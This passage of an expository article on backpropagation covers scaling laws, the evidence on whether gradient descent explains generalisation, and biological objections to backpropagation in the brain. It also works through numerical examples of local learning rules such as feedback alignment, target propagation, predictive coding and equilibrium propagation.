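where L is the loss on new data, N the number of weights and D the amount of training data. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to a series of smaller training runs. In DeepMind's 2022 fit for language models, both exponents were about 0.3. With that exponent, ten times as many weights halve the middle term, and reducing it to a tenth takes about 2,000 times as many.

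A company can use a scaling law to estimate how well a much larger model will perform before paying to train it. That explains much of the spending since 2020, and therefore much of the success.

The law also makes the argument about compute more important. With backpropagation, the compute per training step grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a network ten times larger needs ten times as much. With random nudges, each forward pass also needs ten times as much compute, and in the worst case the larger network needs ten times as many passes to make the same progress, for a hundredfold increase in total. If returns diminish as slowly as the law implies, growth stays practical for much longer with backpropagation than with random nudges.

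Scaling laws describe how regularly networks improve with size, but they don't show that backpropagation causes this regularity. The training runs used to fit these laws all used backpropagation, so we can't tell from them whether networks trained by another rule would improve just as regularly. The regularity may come mostly from the data and the design of the network.

### Does gradient descent explain success on new data?

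A network has to work on new data as well as fit its training examples. Modern networks often have enough weights to memorise random labels, so many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly but fail on new data. Networks trained by gradient descent usually end up with settings that work on both.

One explanation is that gradient descent tends to find good solutions, a tendency known as implicit bias. Suppose a program predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has seen one example, with both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 2. The weights (1, 1) fit perfectly and so do (100, −98). Both weights have the same gradient here, so gradient descent from (0, 0) raises them together and stops at (1, 1), even without an explicit rule to keep the weights small. If the second input then drops to 0.9, the weights (1, 1) predict 1.9, while (100, −98) predict 11.8. Mathematicians have proved that gradient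 descent has similar biases in several simple kinds of network, but *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) notes that a theorem about one kind is usually little help in understanding the next.

The other explanation, which Pakman and colleagues call the volume hypothesis, is that the success comes from the network. Most of the weight settings that fit the training data also work on new data, so any method that finds a fit will probably find a good one. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained one image network with 13 different methods, two of which they classed as not using gradients. All 13 resulting networks did far better on new images than a linear model. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because one of the alternatives, ProxProp (proximal backpropagation), still passes errors back through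 the layers.

A cleaner test removes the learning rule entirely. A procedure called guess and check draws all the weights at random, again and again, until the network gets every training example right. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) used this and other gradient-free methods on very small training sets. It reported about the same accuracy on new data as with stochastic gradient descent, the usual version of gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from small batches of examples.

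Peleg and Hein (2024) disagreed in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributing the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had set the starting weights and scaled the loss. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, networks found by guessing did worse on new data than networks trained by gradient descent. Widening the networks improved the trained ones but not the guessed ones.

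Neither experiment could use a large dataset. A random rule for sorting examples into two categories gets all n labels right with probability 1/2ⁿ. Peleg and Hein stopped at 32 examples, where the chance is one in 4.3 billion. For ImageNet's 1.2 million images and 1,000 categories, it is one in 10 to the power of 3.6 million. Random networks are much more likely than random rules to match real data, but nobody could train AlexNet by sampling them.

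Pakman and colleagues found a way to study larger training sets without waiting for a lucky guess. They used small networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and a program that explored the possible settings by flipping a few weights at a time. The more often the program had visited a combination of training and test accuracy, the less likely it was to move there again. The correction each combination needed for all of them to be visited equally often gives an estimate of how many settings produce it. Some runs took nearly four weeks.

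The table gives their results for the smallest network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. "Random fit" is the most common accuracy on new images among the settings that classify every training image correctly.

| Training images | MNIST, random fit | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion, random fit | Fashion, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
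| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Guessing among ten categories would score 10%, so even a typical random fit to 30 images has learned something. Gradient descent beat random fitting in all 18 combinations of network, data set and training set size that Pakman and colleagues tried, but its lead generally shrank as the training set grew. They conclude that the learning rule matters most when data are scarce, and that this reconciles Peleg and Hein's result with another group's simulations, which supported the volume hypothesis on larger training sets.

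Whether gradient descent's lead shrinks with more training images depends on how one measures it. On MNIST, going from 30 images to 600 cut the lead from 30 points to 13.5 but raised the ratio of the random fits' errors to gradient descent's from 1.7 to 2.2. On Fashion-MNIST, that ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Networks with two-valued weights fitted to 600 images are also very different from language models, so it would be rash to assume that the lead disappears at full scale.

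One theoretical explanation for why random fits work is that a large network can reproduce a small one in an enormous number of ways. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, for example, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output. Simple functions therefore take up much more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones, so a random fit is likely to be simple. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) turned this into a guarantee in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. If a random network has probability p of computing exactly the right function, the number of training examples needed grows with log(1/p). Madhow and Wang (2026) extended the guarantee in *Deep lifts* to deep networks whose weights can take any value within a range, and to training sets with some wrong labels.

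The number of guesses, however, grows with 1/p itself. If p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, several thousand examples would be enough for a random fit to be about 99% accurate on new data, but finding that fit could take 10³⁰ guesses. Madhow and Wang say that their random learner is infeasible. They study it to find out how much of a network's success on new data would remain without any help from the training method.

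A good deal of the success seems not to depend on gradient descent, at least if a small network can explain the data. The accuracy gap on small training sets is evidence that gradient descent does steer networks towards better solutions, but its main contribution is to find in days a solution that guessing would not find in the lifetime of the universe.

### Hardware that suits the winner

A sceptic could still argue that backpropagation won partly by luck. Al Mubasher and Awad apply the idea of the hardware lottery, in which the method that prevails is the one whose calculations happen to fit the available machines. Today's AI chips work best when multiplying large, dense tables of numbers for many examples at once, and backpropagation's forward and backward passes consist of such multiplications. Rules in which each connection updates on its own schedule, using only local signals, leave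 much of such a chip idle. Al Mubasher and Awad find that network designs have become far more varied, but that the largest networks still learn through gradients or closely related methods.

The argument can't explain the billionfold gap in the table, which counts forward passes, because a faster chip speeds up both methods. Random nudges suit existing hardware very well. They need only forward passes, which many chips can run side by side, and the computer doesn't have to store every layer's activities for a later backward pass. The argument also doesn't explain the results Lillicrap and colleagues got by sending errors back through fixed random weights, because that method takes the same dense multiplications as backpropagation.

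Graphics processors were not designed for neural networks. Some companies built chips for neural networks in the 1990s, including some that could run backpropagation, but AlexNet did not need them. The large-scale effort to design chips for deep learning came only after 2012, so backpropagation suits today's hardware partly because chips were designed for it after it had succeeded.

The argument is much stronger for rules that need a different kind of machine. In equilibrium propagation, a network must settle into a steady state twice for every example. A digital chip has to calculate that settling step by step, and if it takes 100 steps, each example needs many times the computation that backpropagation would. A suitable electrical circuit would settle physically, without calculating the steps. Montanari and colleagues describe such analogue devices, built from resistors, oscillators or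 light, and argue that backpropagation's synchronised passes are a source of its high energy use. Networks whose units communicate by occasional spikes are at a similar disadvantage on chips that save little when units are inactive.

Research effort has also favoured backpropagation. Engineers have spent decades choosing activation functions, starting weights, normalisation and layer designs that make it work, and experimenters usually test its rivals on networks built from those same parts. A rival that loses by a few percentage points might do better in a network designed around it. But better chips and tuning will not make up for needing a billion forward passes where backpropagation needs three.

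## Why was backpropagation thought impossible in a brain?

An efficient way to compute a gradient is useful to a brain only if neurons can carry it out. Soon after the 1986 *Nature* paper, two prominent scientists disputed that neurons could do this. In *Competitive Learning* (1987), Grossberg compared backpropagation with other models of learning, including his own, and objected to the way it moves weights around the network. Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA who had turned to neuroscience, complained in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989) that most of the new networks were "unrealistic in important respects". Quanta Magazine (2021) quotes Crick as saying that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation."

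Critics have since added more objections, most of which rest on two requirements set out in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025). A neuron should use only the states of its neighbours and the strengths of the synapses connecting it to them, and the network should need as little outside control as possible. Some objections apply only to backpropagation, while others, if correct, would rule out any error signal tailored to each neuron.

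### Sending errors back through the same weights

In the two-weight network worked through earlier, the hidden unit's error was the output error, −0.8, times the weight of the output connection, 0.4. A computer can read both numbers from memory. In a brain, the 0.4 would be the strength of a synapse, and synapses work in one direction. When an impulse reaches the end of an axon, the neuron's output fibre, it releases a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and acts on receptors in the next cell. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) points out that an error therefore cannot return by the route the signal took. Cells do send some chemical messages back across the gap, but *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) describes these as too slow and diffuse to carry a precise gradient. According to *Backprop Diffusion is Biologically Plausible* (2019),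 Crick made the related point that errors would have to travel rapidly back along the axons.

A second set of neurons could carry the errors back by a separate route, but the backward synapse would also need a strength of 0.4, and would have to change to 0.6 when training changed the forward one. This is the weight transport problem. Grossberg (2020), in *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, restates that computing the errors requires the forward weights, but no connection in the network carries those weights to where the errors are computed. Whittington and Bogacz note that two-way connections between cortical neurons are more common than chance would predict, but that many pairs lack them. Even where they exist, something would have to keep the two strengths matched.

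The weight transport problem is an objection only to backpropagation in its strict form. Lillicrap and colleagues avoided it by using random feedback weights, and *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem* proposes a way for spiking neurons to align their forward and feedback weights. Hinton suggests in *How to do backpropagation in a brain* that forward and feedback connections may not need to be exactly paired, because if many neurons in a layer respond alike, feedback from some of them can replace a missing connection from another.

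*Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* raises a broader objection, that errors would have to reach every synapse at once, which would take unrealistic coordination and bandwidth. This would rule out most neuron-specific teaching signals, whatever algorithm produced them. But backpropagation needs only one error signal for all the weights that lead into a neuron. A brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and, by Hinton's estimate, about 10¹⁴ synapses, so it would need about a thousand times fewer signals than if each synapse needed its own. It would still need circuits that compute a separate error for each neuron, and Whittington and Bogacz say the apparent lack of these has historically been a major criticism. They review several models in which neurons compute such errors from the activity of their neighbours.

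### Negative errors and neurons with one sign

Errors can be positive or negative, but a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. Under Dale's principle, a neuron also releases the same transmitter at all its synapses. In the cortex, this generally means that a neuron either excites all its targets, making them more likely to fire, or inhibits them all, making them less likely to. An artificial unit, by contrast, can excite one neighbour and inhibit another, and training can turn a positive weight into a negative one.

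These facts rule out a literal copy of backpropagation, but they restrict how a brain could represent an error more than whether it could have one. Researchers had already trained networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units, usually by backpropagation, so a network with this separation can still learn by gradients. However, the training itself still used signed errors.

Abel and Ullman (2026), in *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*, apply the constraint to the learning signals as well. They replace each hidden unit with a small circuit that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two outputs:

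y⁺ = max(x₁ − x₂ − θ, 0)  and  y⁻ = max(x₂ − x₁ − θ, 0)

Here θ is a threshold. Each input excites one output and suppresses the other through an inhibitory neuron. With a threshold of zero, inputs of 0.3 and 0.5 leave y⁺ silent and give y⁻ an activity of 0.2, which together represent −0.2. The connections between layers are all excitatory, so a neuron has a negative effect on a circuit by exciting that circuit's x₂ input. Similarly, some cells in the eye respond to increases in light and others to decreases.

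Errors come down through feedback circuits of the same kind. One population of neurons, with activity e⁺, strengthens the synapses onto a unit, and another, with activity e⁻, weakens them. A synapse that carries activity x changes by

Δw = η x (e⁺ − e⁻)

The output unit in the earlier example needed its weights strengthened by an amount proportional to 0.8. Activities of 0.8 and 0 would signal this, and so would 1.0 and 0.2, because only the difference matters. Abel and Ullman prove that in networks of ReLU units this rule makes exactly the same changes as backpropagation if the forward and feedback weights match. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, their networks also did substantially better than comparable standard networks.

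Matching forward and feedback synapses receive the same updates, so their weights stay equal if they start equal, but any initial difference remains unless something else removes it, such as a slow decay of all the weights. The circuit therefore solves the problem of signs but does not by itself solve weight transport. It also needs many more cells, because each artificial unit becomes two forward channels and four feedback populations, plus inhibitory neurons.

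### Keeping errors apart from activity

Another obstacle Hinton lists is that neurons would have to send two kinds of signal, their activity on the forward pass and an error on the backward pass. In a computer program, the errors change only the weights. *The neural coding framework for learning generative models* says this is unlike the brain, as are the requirements that each neuron know the slope of its own response and wait for errors from the layers above before it can learn.

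Hinton's answer is that one neuron could send both signals if its level of activity carried the ordinary message and its rate of change carried the error. Suppose an output neuron first settles at its prediction p, and an outside influence then moves it gradually towards the target d:

y(t) = p + t (d − p)

The activity changes at the rate d − p. In the earlier example that is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the error signal with its sign reversed. Feedback connections pass these small changes down, so a hidden neuron j changes by

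Δaⱼ = f′(zⱼ) Σₖ wₖⱼ Δaₖ

This is the backward recursion again. The neuron does not need to compute its slope, because the slope already determines how far a small push moves it. The scheme assumes that the feedback weights match the forward ones, and that feedback leaves the hidden neuron unchanged when the output has not moved.

Timing remains a problem. In an older model that Whittington and Bogacz describe, each synapse changes twice. During the prediction it weakens in proportion to the product of the activities of the two neurons it joins, and once the target is present it strengthens by the same rule. For the output weight in the example, the total change is −0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.4, which matches the gradient. But if the synapse strengthened during the prediction, it would reinforce the association it should weaken. Every synapse needs a signal indicating which phase the network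 is in, and Whittington and Bogacz say it is unclear whether the brain has one. Brain rhythms might provide it. Moving the output gradually, as Hinton proposed, removes the need for two opposite rules, but learning still has to switch off while the network is only predicting.

The objection that backpropagation needs two separate phases also applies to related two-phase methods, such as equilibrium propagation. It doesn't rule out error signals specific to each neuron. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) simulates a cortex that has a separate population of neurons for errors and learns continuously, without separate phases.

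### Spikes

Backpropagation multiplies each error by the slope of the unit's response, but a biological neuron either fires or stays silent. A very small change to one synapse usually leaves the neuron's output unchanged, and occasionally adds or removes a spike. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and infinite at the threshold, so it is no use for working out how to adjust the synapse.

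Engineers avoid this with surrogate gradients. The network uses spikes in the forward pass, but the backward pass replaces the threshold's slope with that of a smooth curve. Al Mubasher and Awad find that the spiking networks that scale best depend on this method, but it doesn't explain how a brain would solve the problem.

Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues (2020) offer a more biological answer in *Backpropagation and the brain*. They treat spikes as noisy readings of an underlying firing rate. A neuron that fires at random, averaging ten spikes a second, will often produce none or two in a given tenth of a second instead of one. The chance of a spike can still vary smoothly with the strength of each synapse, so the average loss has a gradient even though a single spike has none. Gradient descent works despite a lot of noise if the noise has no consistent bias.

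Hinton thinks the noise may even help. A person has 10¹⁴ synapses and lives for about 10⁹ seconds, so there are 100,000 synapses to set for every second of experience. Noise makes it harder for such a large network to memorise its few examples, and engineers add noise to artificial networks for the same reason.

Spikes may also let a synapse measure the rate of change that Hinton's scheme uses as an error. In many experiments, a synapse grew stronger when the receiving neuron fired just after the sending one, and weaker when it fired just before. If the receiving neuron's firing rate is rising, more of its spikes come after the sending neuron's than before, so the synapse strengthens overall. This fits Hinton's scheme, but the same timing rule could serve other purposes. Spikes are evidence against the brain computing exact derivatives, but only weak evidence against it following gradients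 in general.

### Where the targets come from

Grossberg objects that backpropagation, at least in its classical form, needs a teacher to supply the desired output on every trial. Nobody supplies such labels for what a baby sees. Hinton made a similar complaint in a 2017 interview that Grossberg quotes. He said of backpropagation, "I don't think it's how the brain works", and added that people clearly don't need all the labelled data.

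The best reply is that a learner can make its own targets by predicting one part of its experience from another, as language models do when trained by backpropagation on text. In their 2020 review, Lillicrap and colleagues therefore call the contrast between backpropagation and learning without labels a false dichotomy. A brain could predict what it will see or hear next, and the senses would supply the target a moment later.

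The lack of labels is therefore an objection to one source of targets and does not settle which learning rule the brain uses. It does expose a gap in the claim that brains follow gradients, because following a gradient requires a loss. *Current State and Future Directions for Learning in Biological Recurrent Neural Networks* (Prince, Henha Eyono and colleagues, 2021) reports on a workshop whose panellists agreed that the brain's objective is largely unknown. They thought that different regions probably learn towards different goals, which may support or conflict with each other.

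### Learning over time

Predicting the future raises a harder problem, because the activity responsible for a failed prediction is over by the time the prediction fails. If an animal hears a sound and makes a wrong choice ten seconds later, the synapses that processed the sound wrongly have been processing other things since.

The cortex is also full of loops, so a neuron's activity can later affect that same neuron through others. The 1986 method for training networks with loops, now called backpropagation through time, needs a complete record of every unit's past activity. At one step per millisecond, each neuron would have to store 10,000 values to cover ten seconds of activity and recall them in reverse order. Lillicrap and colleagues find it much harder to see how the cortex could do this than how it could send errors back through a few layers.

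There is another way to do the calculation. Take a single neuron that keeps a fraction a of its activity from one step to the next and receives input x through a synapse of weight w:

hₜ = a hₜ₋₁ + w xₜ

The synapse can keep an eligibility trace, a fading record of its recent input:

eₜ = a eₜ₋₁ + xₜ

Suppose a is 0.5, the inputs over three steps are 1, 0 and 2, and an error of −0.4 arrives at the end. Backpropagation through time halves the error at each step back and multiplies it by the input stored for that step. The trace runs forward in time, so it doesn't need to store the input from each step.

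| Step | Input | Error passed back | Error × input | Eligibility trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 2.25 |

The contributions in the fourth column add up to the gradient, −0.9. Multiplying the final trace by the final error gives the same result, 2.25 × −0.4 = −0.9. For this neuron, the synapse can therefore get the exact gradient by storing only the trace and multiplying it by the error.

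The exact version takes far more memory and computation in a network. A synapse affects its own neuron, which affects others, which may affect the first neuron in return. To track these effects forward in time, each synapse would need a separate trace for its effect on every neuron in the network. If 1,000 neurons were all connected to one another, each of the million synapses would need a thousand traces, for a total of a billion. A synapse also couldn't update its traces from local signals alone, because the updates depend on the strengths of connections elsewhere.

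The practical compromise is to keep one trace per synapse and ignore effects that pass through other neurons, which loses some of the credit. Suppose the sound makes neuron A fire briefly, A starts neuron B, and B stays active until the animal chooses. The synapses onto A affected the choice only through B. If their traces halve every second, less than a thousandth remains after ten seconds, so the mistake barely changes those synapses. Backpropagation through time would follow the error back through B to the moment when A fired.

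An eligibility trace records only which synapses were active and when, so a separate signal has to indicate whether their activity helped. That signal could be a global score, such as a burst of a reward chemical, or an error specific to each neuron. Evidence of traces in a brain would therefore not show which kind of signal it uses. Lillicrap and colleagues suggest that rapid, temporary changes in synapses might also store recent patterns of activity. The brain could then recall a relevant moment without going back through everything in between, much as attention connects distant words in a transformer.

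The strongest of these objections still concerns learning over time. Prince and colleagues found few biologically plausible methods that could solve demanding tasks as efficiently as backpropagation through time. The best methods combined chemical signals with local estimates of how neurons influence one another, but they still fell short as general replacements for backpropagation through time. Max and colleagues have since given their model neurons a short-term memory that lets them solve some tasks involving delays.

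The objection is strong against exact backpropagation through time but much weaker against learning from neuron-specific errors or a global score, because both can work with imperfect traces. The panellists in Prince and colleagues' account agreed that good credit assignment probably requires synapses to follow some gradient at least roughly, though this was a judgment about theory, not a measurement.

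It is also unclear how much of this problem brains solve. In simulations, a recurrent network with fixed internal connections can often learn standard laboratory tasks by changing only the connections to its output. Its loops keep a trace of past inputs, which the output connections can be trained to use. An animal that learns such a task may therefore not have assigned credit over time to its internal connections. Prince and colleagues recommend recording from animals' neurons as they learn harder tasks, such as controlling a complex movement or keeping track of their position while foraging.

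## Can rules that use only local signals match backpropagation?

Most of the biological objections concern backpropagation's exact procedure, so the brain might still reach similar results with a different rule. A learning rule is local if it changes each connection using only information available at that connection: the activity of the sending neuron, the state of the receiving neuron and any teaching signal that arrives. Researchers have proposed dozens of such rules. The main test is whether they can train networks as large and as accurate as backpropagation can.

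Many local rules estimate the gradient without running backpropagation. If one of these did as well as backpropagation, it would show that a brain could learn by following gradients. To show that a brain could learn without gradients, a rule would have to do as well without estimating them.

### Sending errors back through fixed random weights

Feedback alignment, described by Lillicrap and colleagues in 2016, replaces the weights of the backward pass with fixed random numbers. In the two-weight network from the first section, the hidden unit's error becomes the output error times a constant b, instead of the forward weight w₂ that backpropagation uses. Training again starts from w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.4, with an output error of −0.8 and a learning rate of 0.5. The first step raises w₂ to 0.6 whatever b is, because the update to w₂ uses the output error directly.

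| Backward weight | Hidden unit's error | w₁ after one step | Loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (backpropagation) | −0.32 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| b = 0.3 | −0.24 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| b = −0.3 | +0.24 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

With b = 0.3, w₁ moves in the right direction but only three quarters as far as with backpropagation. With b = −0.3, it moves the wrong way. The loss still falls from 0.32 to 0.30 on the first step, because the change in w₂ lowers it more than the change in w₁ raises it, but the loss rises on the second step. After five steps w₁ is below zero, so ReLU turns the hidden unit off and the network stops learning.

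If the hidden unit has no ReLU and passes on its total unchanged, the same network recovers. Once w₁ is negative, the hidden activity is negative too, so the ordinary rule for w₂ starts to lower it. At the ninth step w₂ drops below zero, which gives it the same sign as the fixed backward weight b. After twelve steps the output is 0.95, close to the target of 1.

A short calculation shows why this happens in wider networks. Take one input x, one output with error δ, and many hidden units without ReLU. Unit j has an incoming weight vⱼ, an outgoing weight uⱼ and a fixed backward weight bⱼ. The two forward weights change by

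Δvⱼ = −η bⱼ δ x  and  Δuⱼ = −η δ vⱼ x

so bⱼ Δuⱼ = vⱼ Δvⱼ. If the steps are small, it follows that bⱼuⱼ − ½vⱼ² stays constant. As training moves vⱼ away from zero in either direction, bⱼuⱼ must therefore increase, and uⱼ is drawn towards the sign of bⱼ. The match need not be close. A small step in the lower weights reduces the loss as long as the errors reaching the hidden layer point within 90 degrees of the true ones. Feedback alignment thus begins with arbitrary directions and becomes a rough estimate of the gradient.

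A variant called direct feedback alignment, which Arild Nøkland proposed in 2016, sends the output error straight to every hidden layer through a separate random matrix. All the layers can then update at once, without waiting for errors from the layers above. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* that light scattering in an optical processor can carry out the random mixing. They also identify a weakness of the method, which is that a fixed matrix mixes the errors in the same way for every image. In backpropagation, the route an error takes depends on the image, since no error passes through a unit that is off.

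### Repairing the backward weights

Other methods let the backward weights learn. John Kolen and Jordan Pollack published the oldest in 1994. It gives each forward weight and its backward partner the same update and lets both decay slowly, so any initial difference between them fades. If the weights decay by 1% at each step, about 1% of the original difference remains after 460 steps.

A weight mirror uses noise to measure the forward weight. Suppose a neuron's activity fluctuates at random and the weight to the next neuron is 0.4. A fluctuation of 0.1 then changes the next neuron's total input by 0.04. The average product of the two fluctuations, divided by the variance of the first, gives 0.4, because independent noise from other neurons averages out. In *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks*, Ikemoto (2026) objects that both methods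 need an extra process alongside ordinary inference and learning. Ikemoto's networks need noise to work at all, so the measurements use fluctuations that are already there. On a subset of the MNIST digits, the networks came within two percentage points of backpropagation with up to four hidden layers.

Spikes offer another way to measure a connection. Guerguiev, Kording and Richards (2019), in *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment*, use the sharp threshold at which a neuron fires. Conditions when a neuron barely fires are otherwise much the same as when it barely fails to, so the spike probably caused any difference in what the next neurons do. Their method beat feedback alignment on several sets of small images, including CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of objects and animals.

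The latest proposal, from a group in Bern, is spike-based alignment learning. It relies on small random variations in spike timing, according to the University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026). If the connection from neuron A to neuron B is stronger than the one back, A makes B fire more often than B makes A fire. Each synapse can detect this imbalance in the spikes of the two neurons it joins and adjust itself, so two distant synapses come to match without exchanging signals. In image recognition, the method did much better than models that cannot correct such asymmetries, though backpropagation was still the most accurate. The method needs pairs of neurons connected in both directions, and many pairs in the cortex lack such connections.

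All these methods run something close to backpropagation's recursion, using learned backward weights. They are good evidence that the weight transport problem can be solved, but because they are designed to recover the gradient, they can't show whether learning requires it.

### Errors as differences between activities

In their 2020 review, Lillicrap and colleagues propose that feedback connections could change the activity of lower neurons, and that the difference between a neuron's activity with and without feedback would serve as its error. The connections would then not need to carry errors themselves. A neuron should strengthen its active inputs when feedback raises its activity and weaken them when feedback lowers it. They call this idea NGRAD, for neural gradient representation by activity differences. Hinton's scheme, in which the error is a rate of change, is one version. Others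 compare activity in two parts of the same cell.

*Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards, 2017) builds such a model around pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Their basal dendrites, near the cell body, mostly receive signals from the senses, while a distant apical tuft receives much of the feedback from higher areas. In the model, an image first drives the network alone, and then a teaching current also pushes the output neurons towards the correct answer. Each hidden neuron averages its apical voltage over 20 to 30 milliseconds in each phase, and the difference between the two averages determines how its basal synapses change.

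Their model avoids a separate population of error neurons. They argue that such neurons would become less reliable as learning progressed, because errors shrink and noise can then easily flip their sign, which turns strengthening into weakening. With 500 hidden neurons and fixed random feedback, the model classified MNIST digits better than a network without a hidden layer. This shows that the hidden neurons received useful errors, but MNIST is an easy test.

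In burst models, a neuron's single spikes carry the ordinary message upward, and short, rapid bursts carry information about errors. *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning* (Liao, Ziyin and colleagues, 2024) calls this an elegant solution but points out that nobody has firmly established that bursts encode errors.

Target propagation sends desired activities down through the network, using backward connections that learn to invert the forward ones. In the two-weight network, the output should be 1 and w₂ is 0.4, so a perfect inverse gives the hidden unit a target activity of 1/0.4 = 2.5, an increase of 2. Backpropagation multiplies the output error of 0.8 by 0.4 to get a push of 0.32, while target propagation divides the error by 0.4 to get the increase of 2. Both methods raise the hidden unit's activity here, but in a layer with many units, multiplying by the weights and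 inverting them can point in quite different directions. The original form of target propagation therefore doesn't straightforwardly estimate the gradient. In 2022 Maxence Ernoult and colleagues made it do so by training the backward connections to produce the shifts that backpropagation would compute.

### Letting the network settle

Predictive coding comes from a theory of the brain in which neurons at one level predict activity at another and learn from the mismatch. In a predictive coding network, a unit's activity can differ from what the layer below it predicts, but each mismatch adds to a quantity called the energy. For the two-weight network, with hidden activity h and output y,

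E = ½ (h − w₁x)² + ½ (y − w₂h)²

A larger network has one such squared term for every unit. The terms in brackets are the prediction errors, ε₁ = h − w₁x and ε₂ = y − w₂h. Without a target, the energy is lowest when both errors are zero, as they are after an ordinary forward pass.

Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, creates its weak pull towards the target by adding the loss, times a small number β, to the energy:

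F = E + ½ β (y − 1)²

The network then settles until F no longer changes with h or y. Setting the two derivatives to zero, with the hidden unit active, gives

ε₂ = β (1 − y)  and  ε₁ = w₂ ε₂

The second equation is the backward recursion again, but here it describes a resting state and not a separate calculation. The weights change by

Δw₁ = (η/β) ε₁ x  and  Δw₂ = (η/β) ε₂ h

so each connection needs only the activity at one end and the prediction error at the other. The table shows the updates for a learning rate of 1.

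| State | Hidden activity | Update to w₁ | Update to w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge towards the target, β = 0.1 | 0.529 | 0.287 | 0.379 |
| Nudge away from the target, β = −0.1 | 0.464 | 0.362 | 0.420 |
| Average of the two | | 0.324 | 0.399 |
| Backpropagation | 0.500 | 0.320 | 0.400 |

One nudge gives an update to w₁ that is about 10% too small. The opposite nudge gives one that is too large, and the average of the two updates is within about 1% of the correct value. Using a smaller β also reduces the error.

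Traditional predictive coding does not nudge the output but fixes it at the target. The hidden activity then moves from 0.5 all the way to 0.776, and the updates are 0.276 and 0.535. These do not follow the gradient of the original loss. They follow the gradient of the energy that remains after settling, which in this network is

½ (1 − w₁w₂)² / (1 + w₂²)

or the original loss divided by 1 + w₂².

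In 2024 Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues named this order of events prospective configuration. The neurons first settle into the activity that learning should eventually produce, and the weights then change to make that activity permanent. Backpropagation changes the weights first, and the new activity follows. Song and colleagues argue that settling first interferes less with what a network already knows, and that it learns better in conditions animals face, such as having only a few examples. Prospective configuration differs substantially from backpropagation, but it is weaker evidence against gradients, because the weights still follow the gradient of an energy built from the errors downward, and in the example both weights move in the direction that lowers the original loss.

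### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

In a much-cited 2018 paper, *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues, including Lillicrap and Hinton, tested several versions of feedback alignment and target propagation. Many did well on MNIST, but they did much worse than backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The gap was widest in networks that did not use the same weights at every position in the image. These networks are more realistic, because a brain has no way of keeping distant synapses identical.

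The first fix came within a year, when Mohamed Akrout and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with weight mirrors and with Kolen and Pollack's method, and nearly matched backpropagation. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) describes two related ways of aligning the weights that were competitive with backpropagation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Mismatched backward weights therefore seem to explain much of feedback alignment's failure, at least in networks that share weights across positions.

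Predictive coding instead had trouble with depth. Qi, Forasassi and colleagues report in *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) that accuracy fell once networks had more than five to seven layers. During settling, the error starts at the output and spreads down one layer at a time. If each step moves activities by a twentieth of the required amount, a common choice, the first trace of the error shrinks about twentyfold per layer, or by a factor of about 10¹³ over ten layers. Later steps add to it, but Qi and colleagues found that layers near the input still had far smaller errors than those near the output.

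They boosted the error when it first reached each layer and changed the weight update to use activities from the original forward pass as well as the settled ones. With these changes, 15-layer networks performed nearly as well as networks trained by backpropagation on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small images in 200 categories. They concede that the second change makes the rule less biologically plausible, since a neuron would have to remember its earlier activity.

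In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained predictive coding networks of up to 128 layers. They found that activities shrank or exploded with depth, a problem that also affects backpropagation, and fixed it by scaling each layer's contribution according to the network's width and depth. The networks' accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was competitive with existing benchmarks. Neither task needs anything like 128 layers, so the result shows that training is stable at that depth but doesn't show that the rule can make good use of the extra layers.

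A second problem with these networks is that, as depth grows, the energy becomes steep in some directions and almost flat in others, so settling takes longer. Innocenti and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified case, the settled energy approaches the ordinary loss. In the two-weight formula, this corresponds to w₂² becoming negligible beside 1. The rule then does the same thing as backpropagation, so its success in deep networks may come partly from becoming more like backpropagation.

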